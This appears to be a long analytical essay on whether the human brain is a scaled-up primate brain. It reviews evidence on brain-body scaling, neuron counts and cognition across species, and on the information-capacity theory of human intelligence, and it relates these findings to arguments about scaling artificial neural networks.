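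Miller and colleagues used a model that takes the family tree into account, and they left all hominins out when making their predictions. The model predicted that a primate with our body mass and our place on the tree would have a brain of about 438 millilitres. Their figure for humans was 1,478 millilitres, 3.4 times as much. This probably overstates the gap a little, because 1,478 is an average from fossil skulls. The measurements they list for modern human brains are around 1,250 to 1,270 millilitres, which is still 2.9 times the prediction.

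The choice of relatives to compare us with explains some of the disagreement. A model that uses our place on the family tree gives a lot of weight to chimpanzees and gorillas, the species that Herculano-Houzel considers abnormal. Miller and colleagues support her view of gorillas, as they also found that the eastern gorilla's brain is unusually small for its body. But the apes' large bodies can't explain the increase in brain size among hominins. In the data that Miller and colleagues used, females of *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* have the same average body mass, 57 kilograms, but brain size increases from 969 to 1,478 millilitres. Even the australopithecines, at around 30 kilograms, had brains more than 50 per cent larger than the model predicts.

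### One line, many lines or a curve

Both sides of this argument compare a brain's size with the size expected for its body, so they need to know how brains normally scale with bodies. *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021) found no single normal relationship. It divided more than 1,400 living and extinct mammals into 30 groups, each with its own line on a logarithmic graph of brain mass against body mass. The slope was 0.51 for the earliest mammals, 0.23 for great apes and 1.10 for hominins. Doubling body mass therefore goes with a brain 17 per cent heavier among great apes, but 114 per cent heavier among hominins.

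This is a careful version of the graph that Sutskever showed in Vancouver, and the hominin line is indeed the steepest. Smaers and colleagues attribute the steepness to brain size varying more than six times as much among hominins as among great apes, while body size varied only about 1.6 times as much. They also warn that relative brain sizes are only comparable between groups whose lines have similar slopes. If so, measuring how far humans lie above the line for other primates may not be useful.

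Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, argued that most of these separate lines are an illusion. Using 1,504 mammals, they fitted a single curve:

log(brain mass) = a + b × log(body mass) + c × (log(body mass))^2

If c were zero, this would be the usual straight line. The estimate of c was about −0.019, so the slope falls by roughly 0.04 each time body mass increases tenfold. The slope is about 44 per cent lower for the largest mammals than for the smallest. Straight lines fitted to separate groups will therefore be shallower for groups of larger animals, even if all mammals follow the same curve. The single curve fitted the data much better than a separate line for each order.

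If they are right, part of the gorilla's apparent shortfall may come from comparing it with a line that is too steep for such a large primate. But the curve makes the unusually steep hominin slope harder to explain, since it predicts a shallower slope for large-bodied animals. Venditti and colleagues found that relative brain size had changed at 23 times the usual mammalian rate on the branch leading to humans. In their model the rate is a variance, so the typical amount of change is proportional to its square root. A rate 23 times higher therefore means that relative brain size changed by about five times as much as usual in a given period.

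Relative brain size also changed unusually fast in some other mammals. The rate was 21 times the usual one on the branch leading to Temminck's mouse, a small African rodent, and 16 times on the branch leading to elephants. A high rate doesn't imply greater intelligence, because it only measures how quickly brain size changed relative to body size, and the change can be a decrease. Primates are unusual in how consistently their brains grew. Brain mass increased on more than 80 per cent of the branches of the primate family tree, while body mass increased on fewer than 65 per cent. The human lineage seems to have continued this trend much faster.

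### Composition and size

The phrase "scaled-up primate brain" can refer to two claims. The claim about composition is that a human brain has about as many neurons as any primate brain of the same mass would have, in roughly the usual proportions. The claim about size is that a human brain is about as big as we should expect, given the human body. Herculano-Houzel defends both. Because humans are not an exception under either claim, readers can easily mistake evidence against one for evidence against the other.

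Yet either claim could be true without the other. A gorilla with a 1.5-kilogram brain and 93 billion neurons would have a brain with exactly the composition of a large primate brain, but about three times too big for a gorilla. A human whose brain was an ordinary size for a primate of our weight, but had neurons packed as sparsely as a rodent's, would fit the primate pattern in size but not in composition. The work of Miller, Smaers, Venditti and their colleagues is almost entirely about size, so even if all their criticisms are right, the number of neurons in a gram of human brain stays the same.

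The AI analogy depends on the claim about composition. Its supporters want an example of a design that stayed much the same as it grew, and the human brain is an example only if its extra tissue is the ordinary primate kind. They don't need the brain to be in proportion to the body, since an artificial network has no body. If anything, an unusually large human brain would help their case, because a lineage that added far more brain than its body size would predict is a better test of what more brain can do than one that grew larger all over.

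Miller and colleagues also found that the human neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, is not unusually large compared with the rest of the brain. This supports the composition claim, at least as far as proportions go. The neocortex had already grown relative to other parts at the origin of the group that includes tarsiers, monkeys and apes, and the cerebellum's share then increased in the ancestors of apes. The human lineage seems to have inherited these proportions and kept them as the whole brain grew, as the weak scaling hypothesis would predict. If body mass is left out of the model, humans no longer stand out as exceptional, because primate brains vary in volume almost a thousandfold.

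Their complaint about shared ancestry could also apply to the composition claim, since Herculano-Houzel deliberately ignored the family tree when she fitted her neuronal rules. She reasoned that the rules only describe how brain mass varies with neuron number, whatever path evolution took. She also reports that five more primate species, counted later, gave the same rule as the original sample. This is reassuring, but the test is not fully independent because the added species are related to the original ones. Correcting for ancestry might shift the exponent somewhat, but it is unlikely to eliminate the sevenfold difference between the primate and rodent predictions.

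The cortex is a more serious worry because it matters most to people who think the brain runs one general learning procedure. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues use the number of neurons per gram to estimate the average size of a neuron, including its fibres. The rule predicts 22 billion neurons in the human cortex and the count is 16 billion, so by this reasoning the average neuron there is nearly 40 per cent larger than expected. The shortfall could come from an error in the counts or in the prediction. If it is real, the human cortex is not quite a monkey's cortex with more neurons, and the extra room around each cell body presumably contains more branches, or longer or thicker fibres.

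## Do animals with more neurons think better?

The human brain's neuron count matters to the argument about AI only if extra neurons make animals more capable. Most of the evidence comes from comparing species, which is difficult because no intelligence test suits a lemur, a crow and an elephant equally well.

### Brain size and test scores

Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled the results of many earlier experiments on primates. In 2006 they reported that some species consistently outperformed others across a broad range of tasks, according to a news release from Grand Valley State University. They took this as evidence of a general ability to deal with new situations, as opposed to a specialised ability such as a bird's memory for where it has hidden food. They then compared eight measures of brain size and found that the simplest, whole brain size and whole neocortex size, best predicted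 this general ability.

Deaner's team was surprised to find that absolute brain size was the better measure of cognitive ability, because biologists usually corrected brain size for body size, on the theory that a larger body needs more brain to run it. The most popular corrected measure is the encephalization quotient, an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. But capuchin monkeys have higher quotients than gorillas and do worse on cognitive tests, as *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes. However, *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* cites two primate studies whose results conflict with Deaner's.

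In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues went beyond primates, giving two tests to 567 animals from 36 species. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched someone move it, and had to resist searching the old place. In the second, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of grabbing at the food it could see. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Species with more varied diets also did better, but social group size made little difference.

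MacLean's team described these as tests of self-control, but *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that the tests don't show how self-control evolved. Researchers usually reserve that term for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later, and an animal can pass the cylinder test just by holding back a movement.

A reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, raises a problem with the first test. The food could be in any of three places, so an animal that guessed would be right a third of the time. Monkeys and apes did much better than that, but no other group clearly did. Brain size predicted scores among the monkeys and apes but not among the other mammals. On this test, then, the evidence for a link comes only from monkeys and apes, which are one branch of the primate family tree. Brain size may still matter in other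 mammals, since the test can't rank animals that are all guessing.

### From brain size to neurons

Brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons across different groups of animals. In 2017, Herculano-Houzel therefore used neuron counts to reanalyse the link between brains and cognition. Her commentary the following year, *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!*, reported that the absolute number of neurons in the cortex appears to be the best predictor of differences in performance between species. She argued that correcting for body mass only adds noise and favours animals with small bodies.

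Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, accept that neuron counts correlate with some abilities, but consider them noisy predictors that few studies have tested directly. They also point out that the 2017 analysis ignored how the species are related, the same fault that Miller and colleagues found in work on brain and body size. They knew of only one study that accounted for relatedness and used measured neuron counts. In that study, Sol and colleagues (2022) found that birds with more neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals, more often invent new ways of feeding in the wild. Relative measures also predicted inventiveness, so the study doesn't show that the absolute number is what matters.

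### Crows and parrots

Birds are evidence against the idea that brain size determines how well an animal thinks. The brains of crows and parrots weigh between 1 and 25 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. Yet *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation despite smaller brains* reports that three members of the crow family matched great apes at holding back an unhelpful movement.

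According to The Scientist's *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, parrots have up to 3.14 billion neurons in the forebrain, and songbirds, which include crows, have up to 2.17 billion. Gram for gram, that is about twice as many as monkeys have. This supports the neuron hypothesis, because the measure that separates primates from rodents also helps explain how birds can be intelligent with small brains.

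The number of neurons doesn't fully explain birds' mental abilities. A chimpanzee has 6 or 7 billion neurons in its cortex, about three times as many as the songbird with the most neurons has in its whole forebrain. Herculano-Houzel claims only that crows and large parrots have about as many neurons in the pallium as macaques have in the cortex. So if a crow really thinks as well as an ape, something besides the number of neurons must make up the difference. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that may be necessary for complex thought in birds: a large number of neurons, a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a rich supply of the chemical messenger dopamine, and patterns of activity that support working memory.

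Alternatively, the cylinder test may be too easy to separate crows from apes. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a much smaller songbird also did well on it. Parrots are good at waiting for a better reward, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* questions whether the test measures their abilities properly.

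*Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), by AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, gave 83 people descriptions of how four animals behave in the wild, without naming the species. One bird and one primate had similar neuron counts, and another bird and primate had about twice as many. On balance, people judged the second pair more intelligent, mainly because those animals used tools. This is suggestive, but the study covered only four species, and the result depends on which behaviour the descriptions included and how impressive people find tool use.

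In Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander extended the argument to AI, saying that engineers needn't copy the layered structure of the cortex, since birds manage without it. That is a fair inference, but it fits less well with the idea that primates found a special design than with Moravec's view that many designs can work. Alexander also suggested that the abilities of AI systems "may scale linearly-ish with available computing power". The bird evidence doesn't support this, because it only ranks a few animals, and a ranking can't show whether doubling the neurons doubles an animal's ability or raises it by a tenth.

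### Elephants and whales

An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, an extract from her book *The Human Advantage*, Herculano-Houzel explains that she saw it as a decisive test of her hypothesis that cognitive power comes with the total number of neurons. If the elephant had more neurons than a person, the hypothesis would be disproved. The elephant turned out to have 257 billion, three times as many as we do, but 98 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. Its cortex had only 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in ours. She concluded that the neurons in the cortex are the ones that matter for cognitive power.

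She had some reason to favor the cortex before anyone counted an elephant's neurons. She says she had particularly expected humans to come out ahead there, and neuroscientists already associated the cortex with reasoning and planning. However, she had also expected ability to correlate equally well with the number of neurons in the cortex, in the cerebellum and in the whole brain. She gave up two of these three measures because of a single species, reasoning that elephants can't be cleverer than people. They probably aren't, but since she used elephants to choose the measure, they can't also count as evidence for it.

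Herculano-Houzel's team offered a weaker explanation for the elephant's many cerebellar neurons, suggesting that elephants need them to control the trunk. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, reports about 17 cerebellar neurons for every cortical one in a whale, four times the mammalian average. Whales have no trunk, so the team proposed that the extra neurons might help with sound, though they acknowledged that echolocating bats have the usual ratio.

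Counting only cortical neurons also changes the comparison between humans and apes. It excludes 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons in the human brain, because they are in the cerebellum. The human cortex has roughly two and a half times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. The new measure also leads to some odd predictions, as these figures from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues show.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex |
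|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,500 g | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 450 g | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,400 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,700 g | 3.2 billion |
| Baboon | 150 g | 2.9 billion |
| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 90 g | 1.7 billion |

Herculano-Houzel's ranking, which she offers as a prediction for others to test, places elephants just below chimpanzees. Many people who work with elephants would find that reasonable. But Asian elephants, the only elephants in MacLean's study, had the largest brains of any species tested and failed badly. Herculano-Houzel suspects that elephants have too few neurons in the front of the cortex for such tasks. Giraffes have as many cortical neurons as rhesus monkeys, so if they can't learn what the monkeys can, the number of cortical neurons alone doesn't explain the difference.

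The pilot whale, a large dolphin, was a bigger problem for the theory. In 2014 Mortensen and colleagues estimated that its cortex has over 37 billion neurons, more than twice as many as a human's. Alexander mentioned this figure as the problem, wondered whether anyone had tried to get pilot whales to make great art, and moved on with "Okay, paradigm is fine". A better answer came from Herculano-Houzel's group, which used its counts in giraffes and other hoofed relatives of whales to predict that a pilot whale's cortex would contain only about 3 billion neurons.

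Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues haven't counted a pilot whale's neurons, but they could check the older figures using a minke whale, whose cortex an earlier team had put at 12.8 billion neurons. They dissolved half of one minke whale's brain, counted the nuclei and doubled the result. This gave 3.2 billion neurons for the cortex, close to the 2.9 billion predicted by the rule for hoofed mammals. They attribute the higher figure to poor sampling. The earlier team had examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted no more than 215 neurons per brain. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues estimate that the earlier team's fields of view contained, on average, less than one neuron each.

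This reply is principled, since the prediction came years before the count and could have failed. It persuaded Caspar and colleagues to withdraw the argument they had made against Herculano-Houzel using the old whale figures. But the count comes from a single minke whale, a baleen whale only distantly related to pilot whales, which are toothed. Until someone counts a pilot whale's neurons in the same way, the figure of 37 billion is doubtful but not refuted.

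Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues offer a second defence, which is that whale neurons have fewer branches and contacts than a giraffe's and may spend much of their energy producing heat. If so, even a high neuron count wouldn't make whales highly intelligent. But this defence depends on neurons differing in what they can do, and if they do differ, an equal number of neurons doesn't imply equal ability in crows and macaques either.

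### Extinct humans

Fossils show how large an extinct animal's brain was, and archaeology gives some idea of how the animal behaved. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours. They used fire and made tools from several parts, but left much less evidence of art. Although some people take this as a sign that ability depends on more than brain size, what people leave behind depends on their numbers and on what they have learned from others, as well as on what they are capable of learning. Members of our own species lived for well over 100,000 years without farming or writing, and their brains were as large as ours are now.

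The small-brained species are a harder problem. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until less than 100,000 years ago, had a brain of about 420 millilitres, no larger than a chimpanzee's. By the primate rule it would have had less than a third of our neurons. Yet archaeologists have found stone tools with its remains, and no wild chimpanzee makes such tools. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa roughly 300,000 years ago, had a brain of about 465 to 610 millilitres. Its discoverers claim that it buried its dead deep in a cave and scratched marks on the walls. Many archaeologists dispute both claims, so neither is strong evidence.

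The tools from Flores are better evidence. They suggest that a hominin could do more than an ape with about as many neurons, perhaps because its brain was organised differently or because it learned toolmaking from others. If its ancestors' brains shrank on the island, as some researchers think, it might even have kept most of its ancestors' skills with many fewer neurons. Either way, ability would depend less on the number of neurons among hominins than the neuron hypothesis predicts.

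### Why species are poor experiments

Even a perfect correlation between neurons and test scores wouldn't show that neurons are the cause, partly because there are few independent cases. According to Fessl's *Reptiles are the Real Bird Brains*, a 2022 study of living reptiles, birds and mammals found that neuron numbers had risen sharply only four times in more than 300 million years. Hundreds of species inherited those increases, along with whatever else had changed at the time.

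Animals with more neurons also tend to have larger bodies. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body size accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among primates, and about 80 per cent among mammals. Ranking primates by neurons is therefore much like ranking them by weight, and large primates differ from small ones in many ways, such as living longer. *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* finds that manual skill also evolved alongside larger brains. A species that handles objects well will find most laboratory puzzles easier, whatever the reason for its large brain.

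*Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (2026) suggests that the link between brain size and cognition may be spurious, because brains also have to process sensory information and control the body. It mentions recent experiments in which fish did as well as primates on various tests. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* similarly objects to picturing the cortex as an onboard computer, detached from sensing and moving, whose power depends on its number of neurons. If this objection is right, there may be no single general ability that more neurons would increase.

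Brain size might also matter without the number of neurons being the direct cause. As a brain grows, neurons in different parts of it end up further apart, so its connections may have to become more local. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* describes this reorganisation as a possible reason why absolute brain size predicts performance. Larger brains would then be more capable partly because they are wired differently, not only because they have more neurons in the same design.

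### Larger brains within a species

Comparing members of one species avoids some of these problems, since they have the same kind of body and can take the same test. Logan, Avin and colleagues recommended such comparisons in *Beyond Brain Size* (2018). The results are mixed. Caspar and colleagues report that guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons and do better on some tests, but that a study of laboratory mice found no link between neurons and performance. In humans there is a moderate link with indirect measures of neuron number, though it differs markedly between the sexes.

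Herculano-Houzel doesn't accept that such studies test her hypothesis. She argues that the differences within a species are too small for a strong pattern to show, and that practice and opportunity shape what each individual can do. Her argument is reasonable, but then supporters can't count a correlation among people as evidence for the neuron hypothesis, as Alexander does, and also dismiss the results in mice.

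The human correlation is also the basis for Shulman's estimate, in Patel's interview, that doubling the brain would add about two standard deviations of ability. His correlation of 0.25 means that people score, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation higher for each standard deviation of brain size. He takes the standard deviation of brain size to be about 10 per cent and counts a doubling as eight standard deviations.

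By his own figures, though, one standard deviation is 10 per cent of brain size, so a doubling is ten standard deviations and the gain is 2.5. If each standard deviation instead multiplies brain size by 1.1, a doubling is log 2 / log 1.1, or 7.3, standard deviations, and the gain is 1.8. The gain depends just as much on the correlation, which is plausibly between 0.2 and 0.3.

| How the doubling is counted | Standard deviations of brain size | Gain if correlation is 0.2 | Gain if 0.25 | Gain if 0.3 |
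|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman's figure | 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Adding 10 per cent of the average each time | 10 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Multiplying by 1.1 each time | 7.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

So the slip hardly matters, and two standard deviations is a fair summary of the table. A gain of that size would take an average person past about 98 per cent of the population.

His assumptions are less certain than his arithmetic. The first is that larger brains cause the higher scores. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores, and some of that could come from factors that affect both brain growth and learning, such as childhood nutrition or illness. If half of the correlation came from such factors, the gain from doubling the brain would be half as large. However, errors in the tests tend to lower the measured correlation, so the true one could be somewhat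 higher.

The estimate also assumes that the relationship stays linear far beyond the data. The returns might shrink as brains grow, or increase if some abilities appear only above a certain size. A standard deviation of test scores measures how much people differ from one another, so it is not a natural unit for the difference between a person and a chimpanzee.

The correlation is with brain volume, and a person with a larger brain may not have proportionately more neurons. Herculano-Houzel found that the strong link between brain mass and neuron number seen across species disappears among individual mice. If the same is true of people, Shulman's figure is little evidence of what extra neurons do, even if larger brains raise test scores. Researchers have counted the neurons in only a handful of whole human brains, so nobody knows how test scores vary with neuron number.

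## Could greater capacity alone produce language, mathematics and planning?

Comparing species can show that animals with more neurons tend to do better on tests, but not how more neurons could produce abilities that other animals seem to lack entirely, such as grammar or algebra. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi give the fullest argument that a general increase in capacity is enough to produce them. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its subsystems, such as memory, attention and learning. They argue that genetic changes increased this capacity in humans, which allowed them to learn things that no other primate can.

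Cantlon and Piantadosi argue against "silver bullet" theories, which credit human intelligence to one special adaptation, such as grammar, imitation, an instinct for detecting cheats, or theory of mind (the ability to work out what others know and believe). They object that people have to learn languages, mathematics and most tool use, so evolution can't have supplied much of this knowledge ready-made. These abilities also have little in common, and an instinct for grammar wouldn't help anyone make a spear. A theory with many adaptations could cover them all, but then a theorist could add another adaptation for every ability that needs explaining.

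Cantlon and Piantadosi link capacity to the number of neurons in the cortex. That number depends on how many precursor cells an embryo has and how long they keep producing neurons, so a small genetic change could raise it. But they also describe the human advantage as a greater density of neurons, which is inconsistent with neuron counts. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give figures of about 11 million cortical neurons per gram of brain for humans, 13 to 16 million for chimpanzees and 19 million for rhesus monkeys. Humans have more cortical neurons because their brains are bigger. The theory can still hold if capacity depends on the total number of neurons.

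They make no claim about differences among humans, which they say might have other causes than differences between species. Their theory therefore does not support estimates like Shulman's, which start from the correlation between brain size and test scores in people.

### Partial success in other species

If humans differ from other primates mainly in capacity, other primates should manage simple versions of abilities supposedly unique to humans. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe an experiment with a multi-stage puzzle box. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions from others, but only the three- and four-year-old children copied three-stage solutions. Similarly, chimpanzees use around 20 kinds of tools, but animals rarely use one tool to make another.

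Language shows the same pattern. Researchers gave a bonobo and a child similar training from the age of three months, using speech and a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced. It could distinguish a request to put water in the Coke from one to put Coke in the water, but had trouble with long sentences and with requests for two things at once.

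These results are evidence against any theory that other primates entirely lack the ability. They are weaker evidence that capacity makes the difference. A three-stage puzzle takes more memory than a two-stage one, but it also takes more patience, and children may be more inclined to copy each other. An animal might also pass the simple version of a task by a method that could never solve the harder one.

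### Gaps in memory and learning

The theory also implies that humans should do better on basic tasks unrelated to grammar or other minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi collected many comparisons on such tasks, including these.

| Task | Other animals | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to pick the odd one out of three objects, with 90 per cent accuracy | Chimpanzees: 2,208 trials; monkeys: 3,508 | Ages 3 to 5: 203 trials; age 6: 96 |
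| Learning to recognise pictures | Baboons: 3,500 to 5,000 pictures in three to five years | More than 2,500 in five hours |
| Finding matching pairs of face-down cards | Chimpanzees and macaques: fewer than 4 cards | 12 cards |
| Repeating a sequence of positions | Baboons: 3 or 4 positions | 6 positions |
| Recalling where six numerals flashed on a screen | Chimpanzees: 65 per cent correct | 80 per cent correct |

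The best evidence offered against explaining human intelligence by a single special ability is that apes struggle to remember a few cards. When an ape fails a grammar test, researchers can't conclude that it lacks an instinct for grammar, because limited memory could also explain the failure.

However, the gap between humans and chimpanzees varies greatly from task to task. Young children learned the odd-one-out rule in less than a tenth of the trials that chimpanzees needed. But chimpanzees came close to humans at recalling numerals, and mostly matched them when there were only five. The chimpanzees had practised that task for a year, at 200 trials a week. Children also bring experience to experiments, since most have played with puzzles and had adults explain what to do.

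The varying gaps make it hard to say how much capacity humans gained. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that human memory is 50 times as large as a baboon's, yet conclude that evolution "doubled" human information capacity. The human cortex has five to six times as many neurons as a baboon's. These figures needn't conflict, because they measure different things, but nobody has a formula for converting neurons into capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly, partly because people compress information as they learn it. Without an independent measure, a supporter could explain any animal's failure by saying it had too little capacity.

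Some of their evidence also supports the narrower theory that humans have a special advantage in remembering order, as Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017) suspect. Their *Memory for stimulus sequences* pooled 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals, in which animals had to tell one sequence of sights or sounds from another. Pigeons might need hundreds of trials and rats thousands, while people need about ten. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) proposes that other animals keep only a fading trace of each item. A pigeon that sees green and then red has a stronger trace of red, which lets it distinguish some sequences without storing their order.

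The 2017 analysis included no apes, so researchers later tested bonobos with pairs of colours. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, five people learned to recognise blue followed by yellow after about 22 trials, but the bonobos hadn't learned it after 2,400. A theory of general capacity has trouble explaining this, because two colours are surely not too many for a bonobo to hold in mind. The language-trained bonobo also used the order of words to work out what to pour into what.

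Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that animals fail partly because they don't realise that order matters. They dropped a reward and a paper towel into an opaque tube above a box. If the towel went in first, it blocked the tube and caught the reward. Otherwise, the reward fell into the box, out of reach. Participants then chose between the tube and a smaller, certain reward. In a second version, the same order signalled a reward in a separate container, which the towel could not physically affect.

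Adults chose correctly 81 per cent of the time when the order had a physical effect and 69 per cent when it was arbitrary. Children scored 78 and 52 per cent. One chimpanzee learned the physical version after 324 trials, but none finished the arbitrary one, so the experiment can't show whether the physical connection helped chimpanzees. Reindl and colleagues conclude that earlier work exaggerated the gap between humans and other animals, though it remains large. They list greater general capacity among the explanations still to be tested. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) reply in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* that the new results favour their own theory.

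### How a little more memory opens up new rules

Cantlon and Piantadosi still have to explain how greater capacity could produce new abilities. Their simplest example is the pattern ABAB. A learner that can hold only the first three items has ABA, and the next item could be A, B or something else. If it holds only the last three, it has BAB, which could be the end of ABAB, BBAB or CBAB. In either case, it can't see that a pair has repeated. A learner that can hold four items can compare the first pair with the second and recognise CDCD as the same pattern.

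If all that matters is which items are the same, two items can form two patterns, AA and AB. Three can form five: AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC. Four can form 15, five can form 52 and six can form 203. Going from three items to four therefore increases memory by a third but triples the number of patterns a learner could distinguish.

Still, an animal can respond correctly to ABAB without noticing the repeated pair. To continue ABABAB, it only needs to learn that B follows A and A follows B, which takes a memory of one item. Lind and Jon-And discuss zebra finches that had learned to respond to ABA and BAB, but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. When researchers tested the birds on longer sequences, they responded more to ABAB and BABA than to ABBA and BAAB. The last three items of each sequence explain this, since ABAB ends in the familiar BAB, while ABBA ends in BBA, which the birds had learned to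 ignore. To test whether an animal has learned the general rule, researchers need to see if it can apply the rule to new items.

Cantlon and Piantadosi generalised the point with a computer model that learns patterns by writing short programs. Given the sequence "abbabbabb", it could write a program that pairs two Bs, puts an A in front and repeats the result three times. The model counts as finding a pattern only if its program is shorter than the sequence, since otherwise it might as well memorise it. They compared every possible short sequence with the shortest program that produces it. In general, no program was shorter than its sequence until the model could hold more than four or five items.

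A rough count shows why. The program "repeat (pair A, B) 3 times" has five parts: *repeat*, *pair*, A, B and 3. It produces ABABAB, which takes six parts to memorise, so the program is shorter. The program for ABAB also has five parts, but memorising ABAB takes only four, so the program saves nothing. The program's advantage grows as the sequence gets longer. The threshold depends on which operations the learner starts with. A learner with a single operation for doubling a pair could describe ABAB in three parts.

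The model shows that a very small memory prevents even an ideal learner from finding most patterns. It doesn't show that a larger memory is sufficient, because the programmers also supplied operations for repetition, logic and recursion (applying a rule to its own output). A learner with a huge memory and none of those operations could store long sequences without finding the rules behind them. The argument from capacity therefore also requires other primates to have the same basic operations as humans. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that apes and children share such starting points, including learned associations, a sense of order and rough ideas of quantity.

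They also appeal to theorems about computers. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the number of symbols in the input, it can recognise only regular languages. These are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check. The strings that repeat AB any number of times form a regular language. The strings with some number of As followed by the same number of Bs do not, because the machine would have to count the As, however many there were. With enough extra memory, a computer can recognise languages like the second one.

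But these theorems are about how memory grows as the input gets longer. A monkey's brain and a human brain both have a fixed, finite memory, so strictly speaking neither can recognise anything beyond a regular language. A larger brain could keep count for longer before making a mistake, but that improvement is gradual. The theorems illustrate how memory can limit computation, but they don't prove that doubling a brain's memory would give it a new kind of ability.

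Human development provides more direct evidence. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, apes can do almost anything that children under three can, and between three and five children begin to handle rules that relate four things. Among children of those ages, the ability to deal with several relations at once accounts for 80 per cent of the age-related differences on a standard test of theory of mind. Experiments that reduce adults' available capacity provide similar evidence. When people have to make analogies while keeping something else in mind, they rely less on abstract relations and more on how objects look.

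These results suggest that capacity matters for reasoning, but they complicate the link with brain size. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves say that the number of neurons is set before birth, so a five-year-old's advantage over a three-year-old can't come from having more of them. Capacity must also depend on how a brain matures and what it has learned. Learning symbols seems to increase capacity. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" find it easier to compare relations, perhaps because a token takes up less memory than the relation it represents.

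The theory also draws on AI. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that in speech recognition, vision and chess, general methods with more computing power eventually beat systems with built-in specialised knowledge. They add that larger neural networks improve steadily at some tasks and suddenly at others. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, a news release about the paper, makes the same connection. The analogy is reasonable, but it risks counting the evidence twice. If the success of large networks is part of the reason to believe capacity explains human intelligence, that explanation isn't fully independent support for scaling up networks.

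More neurons might help with reasoning as well as storage. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, Scott Alexander notes that a larger store of facts wouldn't obviously help someone solve an unfamiliar visual puzzle in a minute. He suggests that brains, like artificial networks, have more concepts than neurons, so each neuron must help represent several. With too few neurons, the concepts interfere with one another, and a search for the answer may go wrong before it finishes. A friend he quotes adds that a network with spare units can represent a good solution in many ways, so it is more likely to find one. This is speculation. Alexander calls it only the best answer he can come up with, and he doesn't cite any measurements of such interference in brains.

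### Planning and arithmetic

Planning depends partly on how many steps a mind can consider. Lind and Jon-And calculate that an animal with 10 possible actions can combine them into 1,000 sequences of three actions, but 10 billion sequences of ten. If only one of the ten-action sequences earns a reward, the animal would almost never find it by blind trial and error. Remembering more creates a similar problem. In a world with 10 kinds of event, an animal that remembers only the latest event has 10 situations to learn about, while one that remembers the last four in order has 10,000.

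A larger memory may therefore help an animal little unless it also gets more experience or some guidance about what to ignore. Hoffmann's team similarly found that making a language model larger brings limited gains if the amount of training text stays the same. Lind and Jon-And think these requirements may have kept other animals from evolving language and thinking. They note that young chimpanzees take nearly four years to put together the five actions needed to crack a nut with stones.

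Researchers disagree about whether animals plan by imagining what would happen. Lind and Jon-And attribute much apparent planning to learned associations. *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025) counters that the evidence for mental simulation in mammals and birds is overwhelming, and includes studies of sleep and of the brain's maps of places. If that paper is right, human planning might be a longer version of what many animals do, as Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect.

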